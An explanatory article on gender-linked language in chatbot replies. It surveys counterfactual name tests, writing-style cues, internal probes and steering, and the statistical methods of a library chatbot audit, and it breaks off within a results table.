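# Gender-linked language in chatbot replies, and whether it amounts to discrimination

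## What gender-linked language in a reply is

Gender-linked language in a chatbot's replies is wording or manner that occurs at different rates for women and men who asked the same thing. The best-documented case is a simulation of a university library by Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), described in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*. They wrote emails asking questions librarians often get, such as how a college's sports teams got their name or what a city's population was in 1963. They signed the emails with a female or male name and had three AI models answer as the librarian. Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, from 2024, opened with "Dear" in about 66% of its replies to female names and 48% of its replies to male names. No other word differed clearly enough between the two groups of replies to pass the study's thresholds, and the other two models showed no detectable difference.

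### Three places where a reply can differ

Suppose Sarah and David each ask a chatbot how to renew a passport. Sarah's answer begins "Dear Sarah," and David's begins "Hi David,", but the answers are otherwise identical. They differ in the form of address, which here is the salutation (the opening greeting). In other cases, the form of address might be an honorific, a title such as Ms. or Mr. before the name.

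Suppose David and Sarah both ask a chatbot how to get a raise. It tells David, "Book a meeting with your manager and open with your results." It tells Sarah, "You might consider booking a meeting with your manager, where you could perhaps mention your results." The steps are the same, but the tone and vocabulary differ. Researchers usually measure such differences by counting particular words and phrases. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) compared career advice for users who introduced themselves as male or female, younger or older, US-born or immigrant. It counted hedges ("might", "could", "it depends") and politeness markers per 100 words, and scored how positive each reply sounded.

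Finally, both ask what starting salary to request, for the same job and with the same experience. The chatbot tells David $95,000 and Sarah $88,000. Here the substance of the advice differs, and Sarah may lose money as a result. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova and Eremenko, 2025) found pronounced bias in models' advice on salary negotiation, although giving the same models different personas barely changed their scores on a multi-subject exam.

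A difference between replies is stylistic if it changes the greeting, tone or wording but leaves the information and advice the same. It is substantive if it changes what the chatbot tells, offers or advises the user. The two can overlap. Sarah can ignore the "perhaps" in her advice about the raise, but she could also take it as a hint that the meeting is risky, in which case the tone affects the advice she takes from the reply. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes more finely, into vocabulary and sentence structure, stance (hedging, assertiveness, sentiment), coverage of content, consistency of facts, and recommended sums. The first two groups are stylistic in the sense used here, and the other three are substantive. Greetings have no separate group.

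### How a chatbot composes a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. In *From Tokens To Agents*, an introduction for researchers, Barolo (2026) puts the training material at trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web. Patterns common in the training text become common in the output. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. Likely tokens come up more often, but chance affects nearly every word.

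A model that has only learned to predict text can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it answers users. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats style as central to post-training, which can change a model's reply from a blunt "You'll be fine" to something warmer.

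Post-training can also remove differences between users. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own models, gives the example of a user who types "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini told a user called Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants, and one called Anthony that it was a ratio of chromosomes to crossovers, used in genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. Post-training can add differences too. Wang and colleagues suggest that the library's "Dear" may come from old letter-writing habits in the training text, or from people who rated answers during post-training and applied their own ideas of politeness toward women.

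The model also receives a system prompt, a text that the chatbot's developer or operator places ahead of the conversation. The user never sees it, and it takes precedence over what the user types. In the library study, the system prompt for one university was "You are a helpful, respectful, and honest librarian from Louisiana State University Libraries." In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) describe how the company that built the model writes one system prompt and the business that deploys it adds another. The user cannot read the combined text, and often the other prompt writers cannot either. A system prompt can contain facts about the user as well as rules for the chatbot. Neumann and colleagues found that models described demographic groups with more bias when the demographic information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

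### Why one pair of replies proves nothing

The model picks its words partly at random, so the same person can send the same request twice and get "Dear" once and "Hi" the next time. A screenshot of different replies to Sarah and David is therefore very weak evidence that their names caused the difference.

A single pair of replies, one to a woman and one to a man, is weak evidence of a gender difference. If a chatbot opens with "Dear" in 65% of its replies to women and 50% of its replies to men, and each reply is an independent draw, then only the woman gets "Dear" in 32.5% of pairs (0.65 × 0.50) and only the man does in 17.5% (0.35 × 0.50). Anyone who saw just one pair of the second kind would get the direction of the difference wrong. The remaining half of the pairs match. A second chatbot that uses "Dear" 57.5% of the time for everybody would still produce mismatches in 49% of pairs (2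 × 0.575 × 0.425), against 50% for the first. The number of mismatches therefore hardly distinguishes the two chatbots, but their direction does, because the second chatbot's mismatches split evenly between women and men. For the first chatbot, subtracting 17.5 from 32.5 gives the 15-point gap in the rates.

Eloundou and colleagues use the same subtraction for stereotypes. Suppose a chatbot, asked for project ideas, proposes education half the time and engineering half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of all pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the roles will be reversed. The researchers count both kinds of pair and report the difference, which here is zero.

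Researchers who don't compare the effect of changing gender with the effect of paraphrasing can mistake instability for bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased a sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the first. When they had models guess occupations from short biographies, however, they found a gender bias in a consistent direction that was clearly distinguishable from the background variation.

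*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) uses the term "noise floor" for how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. This rate is above zero even at settings that are supposed to make a model repeat itself exactly. An auditor has to measure it before treating a difference between replies as bias.

Gender-linked language therefore has to be measured as a rate over many replies, and smaller gaps require more replies. With 20 replies to each sex, chance alone typically moves the imaginary chatbot's measured gap by about 15 points in either direction, which is as large as the gap itself. With 1,250 replies to each, roughly the number the library study collected per model, chance moves the measured gap by about 2 points.

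### Fairness toward the person who asks

Most research on bias in AI has been about people other than the user. Researchers typically worried that a system would be unfair to the people it assessed, for example when ranking job applicants, approving loans or advising a judge on a sentence. Researchers also studied how models describe people, such as whether they portray nurses as women in stories. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness toward the people being assessed or described third-person fairness, and fairness toward the chatbot's user first-person fairness. They argue that first-person fairness needs its own tests because people more often use chatbots to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

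The older tests don't measure how a model treats different users, because their prompts include no information about the user. A typical prompt describes two candidates and asks which to hire, without indicating who is asking. Young and Matthews's careful audit likewise attaches names and labels to patients and leaves the person asking about them anonymous. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that a model could pass every such test and still give vaguer career guidance or less thorough tutoring to users it infers are women. Tests of whether a chatbot refuses to help also catch little of this. In the career-advice study by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, neither model refused anyone, whatever their age, gender or nationality, so any difference had to be in how the models answered.

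In hiring or lending, an auditor can compare the share of each group that gets the job or the loan. A chatbot's reply to a request for a cover letter or a bedtime story is open-ended text with no such outcome, so the auditor must decide which features of the text to compare before counting anything.

### The counterfactual name test

The usual way to study first-person fairness is the counterfactual name test: send the same request under different names and compare the replies. The name may stand in the user's message, as in the signed library emails, or in information the chatbot has stored about the user. Everything else stays fixed. For a feature such as "opens with Dear", the quantity of interest is

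P(feature | request, female name) − P(feature | request, male name),

averaged over many requests and many names. If the names are the only thing that changed, and the gap is larger than chance would produce, the names caused it.

The design is older than chatbots. Eloundou and colleagues recount a 2004 study in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications to employers and found that names like Emily and Greg drew 50% more callbacks than names like Lakisha and Jamal. Wang and colleagues describe a 2006 audit in which library staff answered online queries less fully and less courteously when the signature was an African American or Arab-sounding name.

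A name test needs several names per group, as Young and Matthews recommend, because a model may react to something peculiar to one name. First names also suggest age, race and class, so even a test with many names measures the response to these together with gender. The test also keeps the wording of the request constant, whereas real users write differently. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, found that models wrote plainer and less formal documents when requests had more of the features common in women's writing, such as hedges and "we". The names at the bottom had no such effect, so a name test alone would have missed the difference. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found that the size and even the direction of a group difference can depend on whether a name, an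 explicit label or an earlier conversation signals the group.

### Sex, gender and the sex a name suggests

In these studies, the words "female" and "male" cover sex, gender and gender identity, which are distinct. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a consensus report for US health research, defines sex by a cluster of bodily traits that includes chromosomes, hormones, gonads and genitals. Gender is social and personal. It includes gender identity, which is who a person understands themselves to be. Transgender people's gender identity differs from the sex on their birth record.

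A chatbot that sees only a signature has no direct information about the writer's sex or gender identity. It has only a name, which suggests a sex because of the other people who have had it. Wang and colleagues drew first names from US Social Security records of births between 1880 and 2014 and labelled each by the sex on record. They labelled names that occur under both sexes, such as Alex and Taylor, according to the list each came from. Eloundou and colleagues also used Social Security names, but say that by "female" and "male" they mean gender identities. The two sets of results are comparable despite this difference because the models in both studies received the same kind of input, a first name.

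*Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024) reports that most of the language models it tested correctly classified female and male names more than 80% of the time, but gender-neutral names less than 40% of the time. A result for "female users" is therefore usually a result for names that mostly women have. It shows how a chatbot responds when a name suggests the user is a woman, even if the user is a man called Ashley.

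All the audits described so far sort users into two categories. This leaves out nonbinary people, whose gender identity is neither simply man nor woman, so the audits do not show how a chatbot would answer someone who said they were nonbinary. It also hides intersex people, whose bodily traits do not all correspond to one sex; the National Academies cite an estimate of 1.7% of the population. Labelling people by name can also cause harm. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) reports that datasets that assigned genders to scientists who had written language-technology papers misgendered some of them. Using two categories makes the experiments workable because it gives large, equal groups and names that models recognise, but the findings apply only to those categories.

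### Two questions

Any case of gender-linked language, such as the library's "Dear", raises two questions. The first is whether the replies differ by more than the model's own variation would produce, which experiments and statistics can answer. The second is whether the difference is wrong, which statistics alone can't settle. Yang and colleagues note that their method detects whether a model is especially sensitive to an attribute, not whether it should be. A chatbot that fills in a form with the user's name treats Sarah and David differently and does nothing improper. Eloundou and colleagues see a case for going further and adapting replies to a user's likely group, if that serves users better on average, and a case against it, because a name is an unreliable guide to the group. Fairness research has competing standards for deciding whether a difference is wrong, including group fairness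 and individual fairness, and the law has others.

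## How a chatbot picks up a user's sex, and what it does with it

A chatbot normally has no record of the user's sex, so any cues come from text, such as a name at the bottom of an email, a note from an earlier conversation, a remark like "I'm a mother of two", or the phrasing of a request. A model can react to one cue and ignore another.

### Names in messages, memory and profiles

In the library study, the signature was the only cue, because every email used the same standard English, whether it was signed Malik Robinson or Sarah Chen. Wang and colleagues caution that dialect, self-description or a personal style might bring out differences that names did not. People also reveal their names in other ways, such as by pasting in a résumé for the chatbot to revise. Some chatbots ask for a name, as Inflection's Pi did in 2024, when it asked every user for a first name.

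Eloundou and colleagues describe two places where ChatGPT could keep a user's name between conversations at that time. Memory saved facts from earlier chats, most often the user's name, and custom instructions held a profile the user had written. ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. Where the name was stored hardly mattered. When the researchers supplied names once through Memory and once through custom instructions ("My name is Ashley"), the two sets of gender-stereotype scores had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern.

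ChatGPT's memory has changed a good deal since. The original version, from April 2024, mostly saved a fact when the user gave a strong hint, such as "remember". According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, a background process has drawn on past chats since April 2025, and a more capable version of it now underlies the whole memory system. It can pick up details the user mentioned only in passing. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. If the user lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, it may also use the name on the account. A name is therefore probably available in more than 15% of chats today, though ChatGPT draws on stored details only when they seem relevant. Users can't fully check whether their name affected a reply, because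 the list of sources under it may be incomplete.

### What users say about themselves

A user can also state her gender. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether models keep using this information when the conversation turns to topics that people associate with another gender. They simulated 14,000 conversations with three open models, including Llama-3.1 8B, which produced the library's "Dear". Each conversation began with an introduction that stated either one attribute of the user (age, gender, race or social class) or none. Six exchanges followed about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, on topics that were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical, such as beer for men and clothing design for women.

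The researchers then looked for the models' assumptions about the user's gender. They asked outright ("What is my gender?") and requested advice or stories in which the user's gender would matter. They also inserted the words "I think the gender of this user is" and examined the model's internal state and the probabilities of possible next words.

When the user had not stated a gender, stereotypical topics shifted the internal state of Llama and Gemma toward the matching gender. But when asked directly about the user's gender, the models named the one the topics suggested in at most 2% of answers. Asking a chatbot whether it knows your gender is therefore a poor way to find out what it has inferred.

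Stating a gender made the models less likely to infer the wrong one, but didn't always prevent it. When the topics suggested a different gender from the one stated, Llama's internal state indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers to the indirect questions mentioned the gender suggested by the topics 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than before. Gemma did worst with users who had introduced themselves as nonbinary, as its internal state always indicated the stereotyped gender more often than the stated one. These conversations contained far more stereotypes than most real ones do, so the figures show that such errors can happen but don't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

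Models can also use wording as a cue to a user's gender. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to guess a Reddit user's gender from comments about a canoe trip. The model treated "we" and "us" as suggesting a "less traditionally masculine language style", although the comment also contained the phrase "We're city boys".

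### Writing style

Van Koevering and Field tested writing style directly. They took 200 requests for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had GPT-4 rewrite each request in a women-style and a men-style version. The women-style version had more hedges ("maybe", "sort of"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words ("we", "our"). The men-style version was more direct and used "I" and neutral adjectives. For one visa letter, the women-style request began "Could you possibly help us out by drafting a cover letter", while the men-style request began "Write a cover letter". GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters then answered both versions.

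In the clearest result, replies to women-style requests were easier to read and used shorter words. The difference was strongest for emails and job applications and weak for resignation letters, where 27 requests were too few to detect much. The paper's abstract also describes the replies as shorter, but the word count differed only for GPT-4's emails.

GPT-4's replies to women-style requests were also less formal. The formality score compares the numbers of noun-like and verb-like words in a text, and a higher score means more formal. Emails scored 60.2 for women-style requests and 63.1 for men-style ones, and job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7 respectively. For resignation letters, the paper's main text reports a significant difference (p = 0.033), but its detailed results show a non-significant one (p = 0.239), so that finding is best left aside.

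The politeness of GPT-4's documents did not change, which is surprising because the women-style requests contained 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers. A score for confident, authoritative language did not change either. Van Koevering and Field suggest that GPT-4's politeness depends on the type of document, not the tone of the request.

The simplest explanation for the other differences is mirroring, where a plain request gets a plain reply. The researchers tested this by predicting each property of the reply from the same property of the request. The best prediction, for the number of different words in job applications, explained 34% of the variation between replies, and most explained far less. Longer requests even tended to get shorter replies. The researchers also checked whether hedges and the other features carried over into the replies and made them plainer. Some did carry over,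 with emails answering women-style requests averaging 1.5 hedges, against 1.0 for men-style requests. But this carryover accounted for only part of the effect, and only for a few measures.

Some of the plainer language in these tests may come from the chatbot talking to a collaborator rather than from a plainer email. One of the women-style requests in the paper begins "Let's compose an email together", and the chatbot opens its reply by saying it would be happy to help and proposes a basic structure. The men-style request just orders an email, and the chatbot writes it.

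### Names against style

To compare the two cues, Van Koevering and Field ran a 2×2 experiment. They added "Sign off as", followed by a common female or male name, to both the women-style and the men-style requests, which gave four conditions. GPT-4's average replies in each were as follows.

| Reply | Women's style, female name | Women's style, male name | Men's style, female name | Men's style, male name |
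|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email: words | 193 | 210 | 212 | 212 |
| Email: reading ease | 52.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 | 51.7 |
| Email: US school grade | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Job application: words | 281 | 287 | 285 | 283 |
| Job application: reading ease | 34.2 | 34.4 | 31.0 | 30.4 |
| Job application: US school grade | 13.4 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

The name had no significant effect on any measure, and it did not change the effect of style. Style again affected reading ease and school grade, but not the number of words, so the shorter emails found in the main experiment did not reappear. The differences in readability were small. A job application written in answer to a women-style request was about half a school grade easier to read.

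This result doesn't contradict the library study, which found a difference in how a model greeted the person whose name it had been given. Here, the name only specified how to end a document addressed to somebody else, and the researchers measured the document's complexity. GPT-4 was also a different model from the one that favoured "Dear". Names did not make GPT-4's documents plainer, but the result leaves open whether they change how a chatbot addresses its user.

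### How far the style result reaches

The rewritten requests limit what the study can show about real women and men. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewrites kept the original task, but on a five-point scale of realism they gave the women-style rewrites 3.35 and the men-style ones 4.33, compared with 4.37 for real requests. Some of the effect may be a reaction to odd prose. The rewrites also exaggerate the style. The women-style email requests averaged nine hedges each, while in WildChat hedges appeared in about 5% of the text examined and tag questions in under 1%. The link between the style and gender is also uneven. Women are said to use tag questions about twice as often as men, but both studies cited for this analyse film dialogue. Anyone who writes in this style would get the same replies, whatever their gender.

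The four models were small or old by late 2026, and nobody has shown that current ones behave the same way.

It is also unclear whether the plainer replies are worse. Many people would prefer an email that is easier to read, and a job application at the reading level of a first-year university student is not simple. As a first test of how the replies come across, Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of documents. It rated the two writers equally competent in most pairs, the writer of the men-style document more competent in 25, and the writer of the women-style document more competent in 11. This suggests that the women-style documents may make their writers seem less competent, but the result comes from one model judging its own output, and it covers no emails.

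### Reading a cue from inside the model

Researchers can also look for a cue in the model's internal state. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At every layer, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property of the text from these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

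P(women's style) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The researcher chooses w and b to fit examples with known answers and then tests the probe on new examples. If the probe does better than chance, the activations contain information about the property.

Van Koevering and Field trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. Before the first layer, the probes did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. After it, they identified the style of the request 96.2% of the time, and by the fifth layer 98.8%. They were much less accurate at identifying the gender of the sign-off name, peaking at 71.7%, also at the fifth layer, and then mostly staying between 61% and 68%.

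The method may account for part of the gap between 98.8% and 71.7%, so the gap is weaker evidence than it appears that style affects the model more than names do. The probes used activations averaged over the whole request. Hedges and pronouns are spread throughout a women-style request, but the name is one word at the end, so averaging dilutes its signal.

A high score also means little if the answer is already plain from the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe with a "floor", the score a classifier gets from the text alone. Garg applied this to an earlier study whose probes read users' age, gender, education and social class from the activations of Llama-2. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, but a classifier that only counted short sequences of words in the conversation scored 92% to 98%, and no probe for reading these attributes was clearly better.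 The conversations came from role-play written to reveal the attribute, so the probes couldn't show whether the model had formed its own representation of the user. The 98.8% calls for the same caution, because GPT-4 had filled one set of requests with hedges, and a word count might have separated the two sets nearly as well.

Information in the activations does not necessarily affect the reply. Suppose that later layers use only the first of two activations to set a reply's formality, and the user's name changes only the second. A probe could read the name's gender perfectly from the second activation, but changing that activation would not change the formality. Garg cites several earlier studies in which models did not use information that a probe could read.

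To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it. Van Koevering and Field did this with activation patching: they ran a women-style request through Llama, replaced the activations at one layer with those from the matching men-style request, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Replacing activations in the early layers had the largest effect. This shows that the differences between the two requests affect the output. But patching carries over all of those differences, including word order, length and tone, so it does not show that the model detected a woman's style and answered accordingly.

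Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender, since both cues are easiest to read at the same layer. Yet they conclude that style and gender lie along largely separate directions in the activations, which counts against a shared mechanism. A better test would be to train a probe on style and see whether it can also tell female names from male ones.

### Where a greeting gap might come from

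Wang and colleagues offered two explanations for the library's "Dear" but tested neither. One is that the model picked up letter-writing habits from its training text, which would require letters and emails in that text to use "Dear" more often before women's names. The other is that it learned raters' ideas of politeness, which would require only that raters gave slightly higher marks to replies that were more courteous to women.

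Wang and colleagues see a parallel with 1990s research by the linguist Susan Herring, who found that women's online messages had more hedges, apologies and questions. Herring studied women's own writing, though, while the library result is about how a model writes to women. Her findings make a gendered norm of politeness plausible but don't show that the model learned one.

An experiment could tell the two explanations apart. Meta has released versions of Llama-3.1 8B from before and after post-training, and the library study used only the finished version. If the earlier version also favours "Dear" for women, the habit comes from the training text. If only the finished version does, post-training is the more likely source. A researcher could have the earlier version continue a letter, rather than answer emails, and record the probability of each greeting.

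Both explanations are conjectures for now, and either would also have to account for why the other two models showed no gap, and why Llama showed none when it answered for a public library. Llama may have used "Dear" often because it was copying the emails in the study, which all opened with "Dear librarian." But that can't explain why it used "Dear" more often in replies to women, because the men's emails opened the same way.

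### Languages that put gender in the greeting

In English, a chatbot can write "Dear Alex" without knowing Alex's sex. In German, the same greeting is "Lieber Alex" to a man and "Liebe Alex" to a woman. French has "Cher" and "Chère". To use these words, a chatbot has to guess from the name or fall back on a default, usually the masculine. It can also avoid the problem with "Hallo" or "Bonjour", which are the same for everyone. Some German writers combine the endings, as in "Liebe:r". In French, the problem may continue after the greeting, since "you are ready" is "vous êtes prêt" to a man and "vous êtes prête" to a woman.

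A name test that only counted words would show a large gap in German. "Liebe" might open nearly all replies to Sarah and none to David, although both got the same greeting, with the ending that grammar requires. To look for a German counterpart of the library's "Dear", an auditor would have to count "Liebe" and "Lieber" as one greeting and compare how often women and men get it instead of "Hallo".

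Research on gendered languages has mostly looked at how chatbots refer to people mentioned in a text, rather than how they greet users. Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2023), in *How Prevalent is Gender Bias in ChatGPT?*, asked ChatGPT for German texts about professors. ChatGPT used inclusive forms with a colon, such as "Professor:in", only when the request did, and it sometimes got them wrong, as in "Experte:r", which is not a German word. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) gives a French example in which Google's Gemini added a feminine ending to the word for hotel but left "gérant" (manager) in the masculine. *GRUFF* (2026) tests whether models use the right German pronoun for someone introduced earlier, including the newer gender-neutral pronoun "xier". These studies suggest that models use neither default nor inclusive forms reliably, but they do not show how often chatbots guess a user's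 gender when greeting them.

Avoiding gender can also be a mistake. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025), which covers 42 languages and dialects, counts it as misgendering when a system assumes the wrong gender from a name, and also when it uses neutral wording despite already having the user's pronouns. A neutral greeting is safe for a stranger called Alex, but less clearly so for a woman who has told the chatbot how to address her.

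### Removing the cue

**Hiding the name.** In the library experiment, Sarah's and David's emails differed only in the signature. If the library's software removed it before passing the email to the model, the model would receive identical requests, and only chance could make the replies differ. The software could then add a greeting with the name. In ChatGPT, a user can start a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized", which leaves out existing memories and custom instructions. Removing a stored name for good is harder. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat it came from, and to remove the information from other chats, files and connected apps. Hiding the name still leaves other cues. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models reacted to hobbies without any name, and Van Koevering and Field found that models reacted to style.

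An operator could fix the greeting by adding a line to the system prompt, such as "Begin every reply with 'Hello' and the patron's first name." The library study's prompt set no greeting. Wang and colleagues recommend that librarians refine such prompts, but they did not test a refined version. If the model followed the instruction, the "Dear" gap would disappear, and no other word in those replies stood out. The instruction would do little about a difference in formality throughout a document. In German or French, a greeting without gendered endings would also mean that the model would not need to infer the user's sex to write it.

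**Rewriting the request.** A program could rewrite every request in the same neutral style before the model sees it. Van Koevering and Field's main experiment is indirect evidence that this would change the replies, since rewriting was the only difference between their two versions of each request. But in their view, users who have to do the rewriting themselves would pay for the extra text, so a style more common among women would cost more to use. If the company does it for them, it may override a style that they chose on purpose. Van Koevering and Field would prefer models that fit a document to its readers and not to the tone of the request, as GPT-4 already seemed to do with politeness.

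**Steering the activations.** A researcher who has found the direction in the activations that separates two groups can push the model along it while it writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Van Koevering and Field tried this at the fifth layer of Llama-3.2-3B. A moderate push toward women's style gave readable text with more hedging. A push of the same size toward men's style, which might have offset the bias, produced formatting errors and stray place names. Stronger pushes either way reduced the output to repeated words. The researchers conclude that the direction is entangled with features the model needs to write coherently.

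Neplenbroek and colleagues had more success when the user had stated a gender or another attribute but the conversation's topics suggested a different one. Pushing the model toward the stated group made that group the most probable one in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in all of them, but pushing too hard made the model repeat the group's name. They also tried pushing the model toward "no information" when the user had stated nothing, which is closer to what an operator would want for a greeting that ignores gender. This mostly failed, and the models' advice and stories mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before.

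## Predicting a patron's sex from a librarian chatbot's reply

Before a library decides whether to hide patrons' names from its chatbot or fix the greeting, it needs to know whether the replies to women and men differ at all. If it doesn't know which words to check, it can give a statistical model only the text of a reply and have the model guess whether the patron was a woman or a man. If the chatbot writes to both in the same way, the guesses will be right about half the time. If they are right clearly more often, something in the replies reveals the patron's sex.

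Researchers call such a model a diagnostic classifier. Wang and colleagues used one in each of two library audits. The audit of July 2025 covered university libraries and six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three smaller, downloadable models (Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B). The audit of February 2026, which they revised in October, kept only the three downloadable models and added public libraries.

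### Assembling the emails

A program put each email together at random. It picked the patron's sex and one of six racial or ethnic groups, so that all twelve combinations were equally common. It then drew a first name from the Social Security lists, choosing common names more often, and a surname from the 2010 US census, which gives the racial make-up of people with each surname. About 95% of Americans called Wang are Asian, for example, but 2.6% are white, so a white patron in the audit could occasionally be called John Wang.

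The program put the name under a randomly chosen question. The questions to university libraries used details of 30 US universities. The questions to public libraries were written for 50 county library systems in California and were about practical tasks such as scanning a document, uploading a résumé or getting back into a locked email account. In the 2025 audit, each email also ended with the patron's role (undergraduate, graduate student, faculty, staff, alumni or outside user).

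The researchers sent each email under a single name, rather than once as Sarah and once as David. They relied on random assignment to spread the questions, universities and roles evenly over women and men, which works well with more than a thousand emails for each sex. Names like Taylor don't reveal a person's sex, so the audits probably understate slightly how strongly models respond to names that clearly do.

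For each type of library, each model answered 500 emails in each of five runs, giving 2,500 replies. Gemini had 1,976 left after the researchers removed duplicates and failed replies. Each run used a different seed, the number that starts a computer's random draws. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and the researchers set it to 0.7, a moderate value that lets replies vary. The numbers of female and male patrons were almost equal, so a classifier that guessed "woman" every time would score about 50%.

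### Turning replies into numbers

Before counting words, the researchers masked honorifics such as "Mr." and "Ms." Otherwise, a classifier would identify the patron's sex from the "Ms." in "Dear Ms. Chen" and might use nothing else in the reply. First names would also reveal the patron's sex, but they were so varied that few, if any, could have been common enough to be included in the classifier's word list.

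That list, in the 2025 audit, held the 120 most representative words in a model's replies, or 60 for Gemma-2 and Claude, which wrote shorter ones. The researchers turned each reply into a row of numbers, one for each word on the list. The numbers are TF-IDF weights, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In its basic form, the weight of a word in a reply is

(times the word occurs in the reply) × ln(number of replies / number of replies containing the word)

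where ln is the natural logarithm. A word that occurs in every reply gets a weight of zero, because ln(1) = 0, and is useless for telling replies apart. A word that occurs once in a reply, but in only one reply out of fifty, gets ln(50), or about 3.9. "Dear" was in about 57% of Llama's replies to university patrons, so using it once gives a weight of only ln(1/0.57), or about 0.56. Software usually then scales each row so that long replies don't get larger weights than short ones, which leaves every weight between 0 and 1.

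This representation discards the order of the words. "The library is open, not closed" and "The library is closed, not open" get identical numbers.

### Training the classifiers

The researchers trained three kinds of classifier, since each can pick up patterns that another might miss.

Logistic regression works like the linear probes that Van Koevering and Field used, but its inputs are TF-IDF weights instead of activations. It multiplies each word's TF-IDF weight by a number called the word's coefficient. It is good at combining many small differences, but it can't represent a rule such as "'thank' suggests a woman only if 'regards' also appears".

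A multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, can learn such combinations, but it can also learn ones that occurred only by chance in the training data. The one in the 2025 audit had two layers, of 128 and 64 units.

XGBoost builds a series of decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the weights, such as whether the weight for "Dear" is above 0.1, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The 2025 audit used 100 trees, each at most four tests deep.

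A classifier can memorise the replies it was trained on, so its score on those replies means little. The researchers therefore trained each classifier on four runs (2,000 replies) and tested it on the fifth (500 replies). They did this five times, holding back a different run each time, and averaged the accuracies. The margin over chance is this average minus the 50% expected from guessing, so an average accuracy of 53% gives a margin of 3 percentage points.

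### Ruling out luck

A margin of 3 points could be luck. To check, the researchers used a t-test, which compares the average of the five accuracies with 50% and takes into account how much the five vary:

t = (average accuracy − 50) / (s / √5)

Here s is the standard deviation of the five accuracies. The denominator is the standard error, an estimate of how much the average typically varies by chance. A large t gives a small p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from 50% if the replies contained no information about the patron's sex.

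Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so about one test in 20 gives a false positive when there is no real difference. The 2026 audit applied three classifiers to three models, which made nine tests of sex for each type of library. If nine independent tests each have a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Wang and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests to keep the risk for the whole set at 5% or less. In 2026, this gave a threshold of 0.0056 (0.05/9).

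In 2025, with six models, the significance threshold was 0.0028 (0.05/18). The researchers also ran every test on a second list, of function words (such as "the" and "of"), so they should arguably have divided by 36. That would not have changed the outcome, because the one significant result for sex had a p-value of about 0.0006.

### Results for women and men

These are the classifier's margins over chance in predicting the patron's sex, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a result that was significant after the correction. A negative margin means the classifier did slightly worse than random guessing, which also happens by chance.

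| Model | Audit and library | Logistic regression | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2025, university | 5.00* | 1.96 | 2.32 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2026, university | 3.64* | 1.92 | 5.76* |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2026, public | 1.12 | 1.20 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 8B | 2025, university | 1.40 | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| Ministral 8B | 2026, university | 1.32 | −0.40 | 0.88 |
| Ministral 8B | 2026, public | −1.64 | −0.76 | 1.56 |
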